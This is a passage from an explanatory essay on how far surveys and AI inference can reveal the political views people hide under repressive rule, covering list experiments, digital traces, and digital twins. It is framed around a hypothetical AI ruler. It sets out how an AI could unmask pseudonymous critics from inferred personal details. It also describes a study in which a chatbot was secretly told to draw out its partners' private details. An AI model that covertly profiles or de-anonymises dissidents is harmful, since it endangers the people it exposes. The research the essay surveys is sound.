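Researchers can also compare answers to questions that people find sensitive with answers to questions that they don't. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, could do this because a national survey happened to be under way on 25 September 2006, when Chinese state television announced that the Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular chief in Shanghai, for corruption. Many overseas media described the dismissal as a purge of a rival faction. Interviewers had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement, and they spoke to another 281 there afterwards.

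Three of its questions were openly political, such as whether "following the government can never be wrong". Three others were less sensitive, but the authors argue that they would still reflect how people felt about the purge. These asked how happy people were, whether the courts always side with the government, and which group had benefited most in the previous ten years. If Shanghai residents had believed the official account, they should have been pleased to see a corrupt official caught and more likely to say that officials had benefited most.

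Jiang and Yang compared the change in Shanghai with the change in other provinces over the same weeks. Expressed support rose by as much as 35 per cent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). What they call actual support, an index built from the less sensitive questions, fell by 50 to 60 per cent of a standard deviation. People became less happy and more cynical about the courts, but were not significantly more likely to name officials as the main beneficiaries.

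The two changes could have come from different people, all of them sincere, so Jiang and Yang checked whether the same individuals scored unexpectedly high on one index and unexpectedly low on the other. They tended to after the purge, but there was no clear pattern before it. After the purge, respondents also expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they might have taken for officials.

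The evidence that people felt new pressure is fairly strong, but the evidence about what they privately thought is weaker because it depends on interpreting unhappiness as disapproval. The authors point out that residents may have feared that Beijing would follow the purge with economic measures against their city. Someone with that fear could be miserable and still sincerely believe that people should obey the government. An AI that inferred political attitudes from people's moods would have the same problem on a larger scale.

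### How large are the gaps usually?

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments from 1984 to 2017 with direct questions on the same subjects. It analysed 264 experiments in which researchers had expected people to misreport. The table gives the average gap between the two methods in the expected direction, so a negative number means the gap went the other way.

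| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average gap in points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | 14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too low | 8 (0 to 16) | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Too low | 8 (4 to 13) | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too high | 7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | 1 (−4 to 7) | 12 |
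| Racial prejudice | Too low | −4 (−9 to 2) | 9 |

The gaps are typically under 10 points. The authors were surprised to find no clear gap for prejudice. Support for authoritarian regimes has the largest average gap in the table, at 14 points. A ruler could not simply subtract 14 points from his poll ratings, because the analysis implies that only about half of such studies would have a true gap between roughly 5 and 24 points.

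Deflation may also have raised the average of 14, because the analysis counts the whole difference between direct questions and lists as misreporting. Across all topics, the average gap was 12 points where researchers expected people to overclaim and 3.5 points where they expected them to underclaim. Deflation could explain this asymmetry, because it would widen the first gap and narrow the second, but so could the difference in topics.

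A small gap between the direct question and the list experiment does not prove that people are honest either. If 10 per cent of a population are opponents who pretend to be supporters, and another 10 per cent are supporters who pretend to be opponents because their neighbours hate the ruler, both methods will give the same estimate of support.

List experiments are also imprecise. Only half the sample hears the sensitive item, and the harmless items add noise to that half's answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a typical standard error of 4.1 percentage points, against 1.1 for a direct question. The estimate of 70 per cent in the invented example would therefore have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

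A direct question can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment even if people misreport, because its estimate is less noisy. By the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only if misreporting biases the direct estimate by more than 5.6 percentage points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 respondents. Researchers can roughly halve the variance of a list experiment by giving every respondent two different lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them.

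Comparisons between groups are even less precise. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the true difference exceeds about 20 percentage points. This may be why studies of China disagree about which groups hide their opinions most. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, while Jiang and Yang found more among the wealthy, the highly educated and public employees. The 2020 surveys found no sign that wealthy, educated and urban people were the Party's main hidden critics, but suggested that ethnic minorities hid their opinions more than the Han majority did.

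### When people don't trust the protection

Blair and colleagues argue that a respondent will misreport only if four things are true. She has in mind someone who might care about her answer, such as the interviewer or the state. She also believes that they could learn her answer, that they prefer a particular one, and that she will suffer if she gives a different one. A list experiment is meant to change only her belief that they could learn her answer. If she thinks the government can still work it out from the list, she has as much reason to lie as before.

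Promises of privacy may not change that belief. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Before the political questions, some respondents read a reminder that the government might have access to information about their online activity, and others read an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by about 3 percentage points, and by about 6 among people who followed foreign media. The assurance had no detectable effect. People may not have believed it, or those willing to take an online political survey may not have been very worried to begin with. Karpa did not test a list experiment, which lets respondents see for themselves how it hides their answers.

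An AI ruler would give respondents more reason to be suspicious. The list hides a respondent's view only from someone who doesn't know which harmless items apply to her. If an AI knows from her purchases and messages that she owns a bicycle and has a brother but doesn't follow football or drink tea, it can infer from an answer of "two" on the five-item list that she has not counted herself as a supporter. Harmless items about tastes and opinions would be harder to look up than facts, but an AI might be able to infer them too. A die protects her better, as long as she rolls it out of sight and there is no camera in the room.

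### A check on what an AI infers

When people are afraid to answer honestly, their answers to direct questions can't serve as ground truth for an AI's estimates of their private attitudes. An AI trained to predict those answers would learn to predict the preferences people state in public, including the false ones.

Indirect surveys are among the few outside checks on an AI's estimates of private opinion. Suppose an AI estimates from people's posts that 90 per cent of them support its rule. An independent list experiment puts support at 70 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 points, and a placebo list shows that the list format barely lowers the result. The AI's estimate is then probably too high, however much data it used.

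Even if the two figures agree, the AI may be wrong about who the opponents are, because mistakes in both directions can cancel out. Comparing the AI's estimates with list experiments region by region would be a stricter test, but it would need very large samples because list experiments are poor at detecting differences between groups.

The check also depends on the ruler's permission. Jiang and Yang note that Chinese law requires researchers to register political surveys with the authorities, who forbid certain topics. China Leadership Monitor, a publication on Chinese politics, reports that such research continues, although conditions have tightened under Xi. To get an honest check on its own popularity, an AI would have to let someone else run the survey and give up access to the individual answers.

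## How well do digital traces reveal what people think?

Surveys depend on people's cooperation, but researchers can read most people's *digital traces* without asking them anything. These are records left by online activity, such as posts, likes, searches or the advertisements that appear on someone's screen. AI can often infer from them which political side someone is on. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who had already made their politics known, so their attitudes least need inferring.

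### Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) reported the best-known early result of this research in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. The paper used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had each liked about 170 bands, brands, films and other things on average. The researchers reduced each person's likes to at most 100 numbers, trained a simple statistical model to predict personal traits from those numbers, and tested it on volunteers left out of the training.

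The paper reports that the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases. That figure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, not the share of people it classifies correctly. If one Democrat and one Republican are picked at random, the model will give the Democrat the more Democratic score 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

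Classifying one person is harder than ranking two people when you know that one comes from each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.85 would correctly classify about 77 per cent of individuals in an evenly split population.

The difference matters more when the group is small. The model's AUC for telling gay men from heterosexual men was 0.88, and 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample counted as gay. On the same bell-curve assumption, if a cut-off classified 80 per cent of each group correctly, only about 15 per cent of the men it flagged as gay would be gay.

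The model relied mostly on indirect clues. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so it used weaker but more common signals, such as liking Britney Spears. People who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats. If tastes are linked to political attitudes in this way, someone who never mentions politics online may still reveal her views through the pages she likes.

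### Ordinary conversation

In 2013, researchers needed data from thousands of people with known traits to train such a model. A large language model has learned many of these associations from its training text, so a researcher can now give it something a person wrote and ask it to infer that person's traits.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, did this with two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 Debate.org users whose profiles said they were Republicans or Democrats. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a Democratic one. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments in those forums had, on average, more upvotes than downvotes, and assigned them the forum's party. They then collected these users' recent comments from outside the two forums.

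The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one text at a time. On Debate.org, a text was everything a user had argued in one debate, and on Reddit it was all of a user's collected comments in one forum. For each text, GPT-4o named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The study reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. For Republicans, *precision* is the share of the people whom the model calls Republican who really are, and *recall* is the share of all Republicans whom it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

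F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. If it labels very few people as Republicans but is nearly always right when it does, it might have a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 10 per cent, which gives an F1 of only 0.18. Lee and colleagues average the F1 scores for the two parties. Their groups are almost equal in size, so random guessing gives about 0.5, and an F1 of 0.8 means roughly that the model is right about four people in five.

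GPT-4o could infer little about a person's party affiliation from a single text. Its F1 was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, including political texts. It did much better when the researchers combined several texts by the same person and gave priority to those it was most confident about. Suppose GPT-4o reads five texts by one user. It labels three of them Republican, with confidences of 1, 1 and 2, and two Democratic, both with a confidence of 5. A majority vote would classify her as a Republican, but the researchers' most successful rule counts only the texts with the highest confidence, so it classifies her as a Democrat.

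| Material | One non-political text | All of a person's non-political texts | All of a person's political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o inferred Reddit users' party almost as well from their non-political conversation as from their political conversation. Combining each person's texts probably helped more on Reddit than on Debate.org because the researchers had about 23 texts per person, compared with about six. The Reddit users' party may also have been easier to infer because the researchers had chosen people whom fellow partisans liked.

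Some of the "non-political" texts are about political issues, because the label covers every category except the one called Politics. It includes debates about abortion under Health and about the minimum wage under Economics. On Debate.org, texts about religion gave an F1 of 0.742, almost as high as texts about politics, while sport, music and fashion gave much lower scores. But open political argument does not explain the whole result. The researchers report that accuracy remained strong when they repeated the analysis after using trained classifiers to filter out texts with political content. Some of the useful clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift.

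The task was also easy in one respect, because it had only two possible answers. Cutler and Kulis (2018), in *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, used an older method to sort people into twelve political identities, including "anarchist", "libertarian" and "hates politics". The method was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for always guessing the most common identity. Rulers who want to know whether people accept their rule may need finer distinctions than Republican or Democrat, because someone can dislike a ruler and still prefer that ruler to the alternatives.

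### Personal details

Language models are also good at working out facts about a writer. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

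The eight attributes did not include political views. The researchers also did not know the true answers, so they read the profiles and recorded what they thought each person's age, income and other attributes were. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If a user had misled the readers and the model into the same wrong answer, the study would have counted it as correct.

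Personal details could still help an observer find hidden attitudes. Someone who praises a ruler under her own name may criticise that ruler under a pseudonym. If an AI can infer from the pseudonymous account that its owner is a 47-year-old female nurse from a particular suburb, it may be able to work out who she is and read her candid opinions directly. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research that found that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half the US population.

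A few careless posts may be enough to reveal someone's personal attributes. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers such attributes and cites the posts it used for each answer. On 208 Reddit users with long comment histories, it got age and sex right 85 per cent of the time, and it typically cited only about 3 per cent of a user's posts.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may do better than these studies suggest. There is little published evidence on this, partly because researchers keep using older models so that they can compare results. Khan and colleagues were still using GPT-4o in September 2026. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on people's conversations with chatbots. The model's inferences about where people lived earned high scores for accuracy in 67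 per cent of cases, but its inferences about family composition did so in only 45 per cent. Research on advertising has directly compared older and newer models on a political question.

### Advertisements

People choose what to post but have little control over which advertisements they see. Platforms select these advertisements using data about each user, so the advertisements may reveal some of what the platform has inferred. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers explicitly target people by political belief, but its systems can still send different advertisements to people with different politics because those people respond to different things.

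Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how much an outsider could learn this way. Australian volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook, and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers analysed 435,000 advertisements shown to 891 people between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile.

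The model did well on gender, with 76 per cent correct. For party preference it chose between Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, another party and none, and it was right 41.6 per cent of the time. The paper calls this dramatically better than its baselines, which drew on national figures and scored 20 per cent or less. But the volunteers were not typical Australians. Labor supporters made up 37 per cent of them and Coalition supporters only 3 per cent, so guessing "Labor" every time would have scored 37 per cent. The model, using the advertisements, beat that by less than five points.

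The advertisements carried some political information. The model's F1, averaged over the five options, was 0.26, compared with about 0.11 for always answering "Labor". This is well short of the "surprising accuracy" that UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, claims for inferences from advertisements.

The researchers also gave 100 browsing sessions to six people and to several models.

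| | Gender | Party preference |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 31% |

The newer models were much better than the older ones at inferring gender but no better at inferring party. A hundred sessions are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and both newer models date from 2025. Still, the result suggests that a few advertisements contain little information about party, and that an observer would learn more from additional traces of a person than from closer analysis of one browsing session.

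Where people go online seems to reveal more. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, studied about 91,000 Reddit users who displayed their results from a political quiz beside their names. Their best models used only counts of how often each user took part in different non-political forums. These models predicted whether people were on the economic left or right with up to 91 per cent accuracy, and their position on social questions with up to 83 per cent. Adding the words of people's comments hardly improved the predictions. This matters for preference falsification because someone who chooses her words carefully may not think to hide an interest in gardening or motorcycles.

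### Are searches more honest than posts?

People have less reason to pretend when they search online than when they post. Other people see a post, so it can bring the author approval or trouble, which in Kuran's terms is a reputational payoff. A search normally has no audience, and someone who types a false question doesn't get the answer she wants.

The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz used Google searches to study racial prejudice, which people may not admit to in surveys. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (2014), he measured the percentage of searches in each part of the United States that contained racially charged language. He then compared Barack Obama's share of the vote with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who had run for president four years earlier. Obama did worse than Kerry's results would predict in areas where such searches were common.

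The American Prospect, a political magazine, quotes his comparison of Denver and Wheeling, West Virginia, where Kerry had won about half the vote. Given the national swing to the Democrats in 2008, Obama should have won about 57 per cent in both. He won 57 per cent in Denver, which had one of the lowest rates of racially charged searches in the country, but less than 48 per cent in Wheeling, which had one of the highest.

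The New Republic's *Study*, an article critical of this research, reports Stephens-Davidowitz's estimate that racism reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points. It objects that Democrats had been losing support for years before Obama ran in the South and Appalachia, where racist searches were also most common. Many white liberal candidates might have done badly there too. Comparing Obama's results with Kerry's accounts for how Democratic each area was in 2004, but not for a decline already under way.

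The American Prospect also notes that the size of the effect depends on what the real election is compared with. Stephens-Davidowitz compares it with an election in which every area is as unprejudiced as the least prejudiced one, rather than one in which the candidate is white. The magazine adds that surveys that ask people openly about their prejudice also produce estimates of about 5 points. If both methods give similar results, the searches may not have uncovered much that people were hiding. Blair and colleagues' results on racial prejudice also suggest this.

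The study's method is still instructive because it checks a digital trace against the results of a secret ballot, which test inferences about hidden attitudes much better than statements on a public profile do. But researchers can match searches to votes only for whole areas, so the comparison cannot show whether the people who made the searches were the ones who voted against Obama.

An AI ruler might have access to each person's searches, but it would still have to interpret them. Someone who looks up a banned opposition newspaper may support the opposition, or may be a loyal official who wants to know what the newspaper publishes. People also search frankly only while they believe nobody is watching.

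### Disclosers and falsifiers

To be useful to a ruler, AI must work on people who falsify their views, because people who declare their opposition can be found without it. None of these studies measures accuracy on people known to be falsifying, which would require ground truth about what those people privately think. The researchers used the following instead.

| Trace | What the researchers treated as the person's true politics |
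|---|---|
| Facebook likes | Political views on the person's Facebook profile |
| Debate.org arguments | Party on the person's Debate.org profile |
| Reddit comments | Approval from others in a partisan forum |
| Choice of Reddit forums | Quiz result displayed beside the person's name |
| Advertisements | Answers to a research questionnaire |

The first four are public preferences. If a Facebook user privately supported the Republicans but called herself a Democrat, Kosinski and colleagues would have counted her as a Democrat. They would also have counted a gay man as straight if his profile said he was interested in women.

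Such labels can make a worse method look better. Suppose 1,000 people state their politics and 100 are falsifiers. A model that correctly inferred what everyone privately thought would score only 90 per cent, because it would disagree with the falsifiers' labels. A model that only reproduced what people said in public would score 100 per cent, despite being wrong about every falsifier. The distortion may be small in the United States, where supporting either main party is usually safe and there may be few falsifiers, but it could be enormous where almost everyone claims to support the ruler.

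The questionnaire is better because the volunteers answered it for researchers, not for an audience of friends. Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) also used survey answers in *Parsimonious Data*. They asked a sample of Danes which of nine parties they would vote for, and matched 659 of them to their likes of posts by parties and politicians. A model based on these likes predicted people's choice with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 36 per cent for a model based on their social background and their answers to questions about political values.

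The study also shows how much such results depend on whom the researchers include. When they kept only people who had liked at least seven political posts, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. When they used a simpler rule and also required that at least 80 per cent of those likes go to one party, accuracy rose to 91 per cent, but only 153 people were left. The method works best on people who are most open about their loyalties. Only 23 per cent of Danes had publicly liked a political post, so the method had no likes to use for the rest.

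Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sample over-represents people who are willing to reveal their politics. Such people probably write differently from people who misrepresent their views. GPT-4o was most confident about texts that contained words like "tax" and "abortion", which someone hiding her views would either avoid or use to support the official position.

The rule that worked best for Lee and colleagues might even make this problem worse. It relies on the texts the model is most confident about, and for someone who misrepresents her views in public, these could be her strongest declarations of loyalty. If she writes three glowing tributes to the ruler and 40 faintly resentful comments about queues and prices, the rule could discard the comments and classify her as a supporter.

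Some of the accuracy may also carry over to people who hide their views. Pretending to support a ruler doesn't change someone's age, home town or taste in music. If these are associated with opposition among people who speak freely, they may also be among people who don't. Falsifiers may guard what they say about politics more carefully than which forums they visit, and Kitchener and colleagues found that the forums people visited were a better guide to their views than what they said.

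An AI can learn which tastes go along with opposition only from people whose attitudes it knows. Suppose it learns from open dissidents, who are mostly students in the capital, that opponents like a certain band. Frightened opponents in the provinces may be middle-aged and never have heard of it, so the AI would find more students and miss them. If it relies on age and region instead, it can at best estimate what proportion of people of a given age and region oppose the ruler. But in a country where most opponents are hiding, that proportion is unknown, and it is what the AI was supposed to find out.

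Staab and colleagues ran one test that involved deliberate concealment, though of facts and not attitudes. They gave a chatbot secret instructions to find out its conversation partners' location, age and sex. The partners were also AI systems, each playing an invented person and told not to reveal these details. The chatbot guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. On real Reddit posts, the same model had scored between 78 and 98 per cent on those three attributes. Concealment may account for part of the difference, but the researchers had also based the invented people on the hardest of their real examples. An AI playing a role faces no consequences if its details are discovered, so it may be a poor guide to how frightened people behave.

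Researchers could run better tests by comparing what people posted before they emigrated from a repressive country with what they said once they were safe, though emigrants are not typical and may have changed their minds. They could also pay people to write in support of a party they oppose and test whether a model can detect the pretense. That would provide reliable ground truth, but the participants would be pretending only briefly, without the fear or years of practice of people who hide their views under a dictatorship. Researchers also need some candid answers to check models built from long interviews or questionnaires.

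### How a hidden error rate can reverse a majority

A ruler who only wants to know how many people oppose it can correct for an AI's mistakes about individuals, as in the earlier example of 50 opponents among 1,000 people. The correction uses two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of real opponents whom the AI flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of supporters whom it flags by mistake. The general formula is

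true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose an AI flags 44 per cent of citizens as opponents of their ruler. It wrongly flags 20 per cent of supporters, and researchers have found that it detects 80 per cent of open dissidents. The true share of opponents then appears to be (44 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 40 per cent, and the ruler would conclude that most citizens are supporters.

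But most opponents in this country are falsifiers, who are harder to detect. If the AI detects only 60 per cent of all opponents, their true share of the population is (44 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 60 per cent. So with the same people flagged, a majority of the population opposes the ruler.

| Detection rate among all opponents | True share of opponents if 44% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34% |
| 80% | 40% |
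| 70% | 48% |
| 68% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% |

The majority changes sides at a detection rate of 68 per cent. The rate can fall below that even if the AI detects many of the falsifiers. For example, if half of all opponents are open dissidents and half are falsifiers, and the AI detects 80 per cent of the dissidents and 40 per cent of the falsifiers, its overall detection rate is 60 per cent. The ruler knows neither how well the AI detects falsifiers nor what proportion of opponents are falsifying, and would need both to calculate this rate.

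An error in the false-positive rate can have the same effect. If the AI does detect 80 per cent of opponents but wrongly flags 5 per cent of supporters rather than 20, the true share of opponents is 52 per cent.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. With traces from ten million people, random error would affect the flagged share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The ruler would know almost exactly that the AI flags 44 per cent of the population, but not whether that meant 40 or 60 per cent opposition.

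With an independent estimate of the true share of opponents, the ruler could use the formula in reverse to find the detection rate. Suppose a well-protected list experiment puts opposition at 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 8 points. If the false-positive rate is 20 per cent, the AI's detection rate must be between about 55 and 66 per cent, so the 80 per cent measured on open dissidents cannot be right for the whole population. A genuinely secret ballot would give a more precise answer. The ruler would still need to know the false-positive rate, and could measure it only by finding some people who were certain to be real supporters.

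## Can a model of one person predict that person's private answers?

Digital traces show only what people happen to leave behind. Researchers can also ask someone many questions, give her answers to a language model, and have it predict how she would answer new ones. A model set up this way is often called a *digital twin*. If twins were accurate enough, a ruler could find out whether a citizen supported him without asking her.

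### How researchers build and score a twin

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built an AI model of each of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and then about topics such as race and arrests. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

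To make a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript and survey answers into the model's prompt and told it to imitate that person. They left out the person's answers to the questions they were about to ask the twin. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. The 2026 revision of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
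|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradict themselves on about a fifth of the questions, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to get every answer right. Researchers therefore often report *normalised accuracy*, which is the share of a person's answers that the twin predicts correctly, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. If a twin predicts 60 of her 100 answers correctly and she repeats 80 of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.75. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes Park and colleagues' earlier figures as 0.74 for twins based on demographic details, 0.83 for those based on interviews and 0.86 for those based on interviews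 and surveys. With the revised averages, the last figure would be about 0.92.

These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, would give a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3 ÷ 79.5). The best twins close about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, which is a fairer measure of what they add about individuals and still a strong result.

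The twins' accuracy depended more on what people said than on how they said it. When the researchers replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell by less than a point. Removing a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered it by only 2.3 points. In the interviews, people directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

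In the economic games, though, twins built from interviews and surveys came no closer to people's choices than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This should worry a ruler, who wants to know what people would do if the pressure on them changed.

Five of the authors have founded or hold shares in companies that develop such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before the companies existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

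### Asking the twins something new

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The standard test holds back 88 of the questions, according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy. That is about 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when retested, which looks similar to Park and colleagues' result.

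Toubia and 22 co-authors invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people's answers on 164 outcomes with those of their digital twins, which were made by giving GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

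| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and preferences were no more accurate, to a statistically detectable degree, than twins given 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too, but it was still low, at 0.197. If the answers followed bell curves, a correlation of that size would mean that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

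A model's predictions can correlate more strongly with people's answers without being more accurate, because accuracy measures only how close each prediction is to the answer. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given more information about them predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

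Park and colleagues originally reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Almost everyone agrees that theft is wrong and few people want their taxes doubled, so by their method, a model that always gave the most popular answer would correlate well with nearly anybody's answers. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a ruler who wants to know which citizens oppose him.

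The choice of questions probably matters too. A two-hour interview about someone's life is more relevant to survey questions about religion, family and work than to whether that person would share a particular article. In the revised study, the correlation on survey questions with ordered answers is 0.64, compared with 0.76 when people answered the same questions again, though the statistical method differs from Peng and colleagues'. Some of the improvement may come from a better model, but Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1, whose best correlation under any setting was 0.232.

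Other recent tests produced results closer to Peng and colleagues' than to Park and colleagues'. *PrivacySIM* (2026) gave nine leading models the demographics, past experiences and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 real users and had them predict whether each user would share data in various situations. The best model was right 40.4 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) inferred personality from people's writing, and many of the predictions stayed close to what a model would say about people in general.

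### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Like other methods, a model can match a population's average but still predict poorly which people hold which views. Suppose 70 of 100 citizens support a ruler and 30 oppose him. The table compares three invented models.

| Model | Estimated support | People classified correctly | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone a supporter | 100% | 70 | 0 of 30 |
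| Calls 70 people supporters at random | 70% | about 58 | about 9 of 30 |
| Confuses 10 opponents and 10 supporters | 70% | 80 | 20 of 30 |

The random model matches the overall level of support exactly, but its predictions contain no information about any individual. The model that labels everyone a supporter classifies more people correctly than the random model, but it identifies no opponents.

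Current models are quite good at estimating how groups answer surveys. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given a few examples and estimated how groups of Europeans had answered opinion surveys. On average, about 6 per cent of its simulated answers would have had to change for the distribution to match the real one. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) argues from European survey data that simulated respondents reflect a model's assumptions about a country, so the model can produce plausible national figures without distinguishing one French respondent from another.

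Peng and colleagues found a similar problem even in twins built from detailed information about a person. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers. Park and colleagues' most detailed twins did better, agreeing with their own person on 73 per cent of questions and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent. So detailed twins need not give generic answers, at least on familiar survey questions.

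### Predicting one attitude from others

A citizen's opinions on schools, art or the weather may reveal her politics, just as her likes can. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could make this kind of inference.

Researchers asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. Some views with no obvious connection went together. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns were bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a person's response to one statement and had it predict their response to another, for every possible pair. Its predictions largely reproduced the pattern of correlations, even among statements with little similarity in meaning.

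Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a real person's answers to eight statements and had it choose that person's exact answer to another statement from five options. When they excluded every statement similar to the one being predicted, GPT-4o was right 41.9 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 29.4 per cent. A statistical model trained on the other participants' answers was right 45.5 per cent of the time using the same eight statements, so GPT-4o came fairly close to the best accuracy the researchers could get from them. A more capable model might not do much better unless it also had more information about each person.

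The test gave GPT-4o some help that a ruler wouldn't have. Ma and Powell used everyone's answers to the target to choose the eight dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with it. Nobody has those answers where people hide what they think of the ruler.

GPT-4o also seemed to overstate how closely attitudes are linked. The correlations between people's attitudes ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1. Some of this comes from the method, since a model that always gives its single best guess can turn a weak link into a perfect correlation. But Park and colleagues' twins also overstated links between attitudes and political ideology. The average strength of these correlations was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 among the best twins and 0.57 among the twins based on demographics. An AI with this fault would infer too much from one unorthodox opinion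 and misjudge people with mixed politics.

### Would a twin repeat the falsehood?

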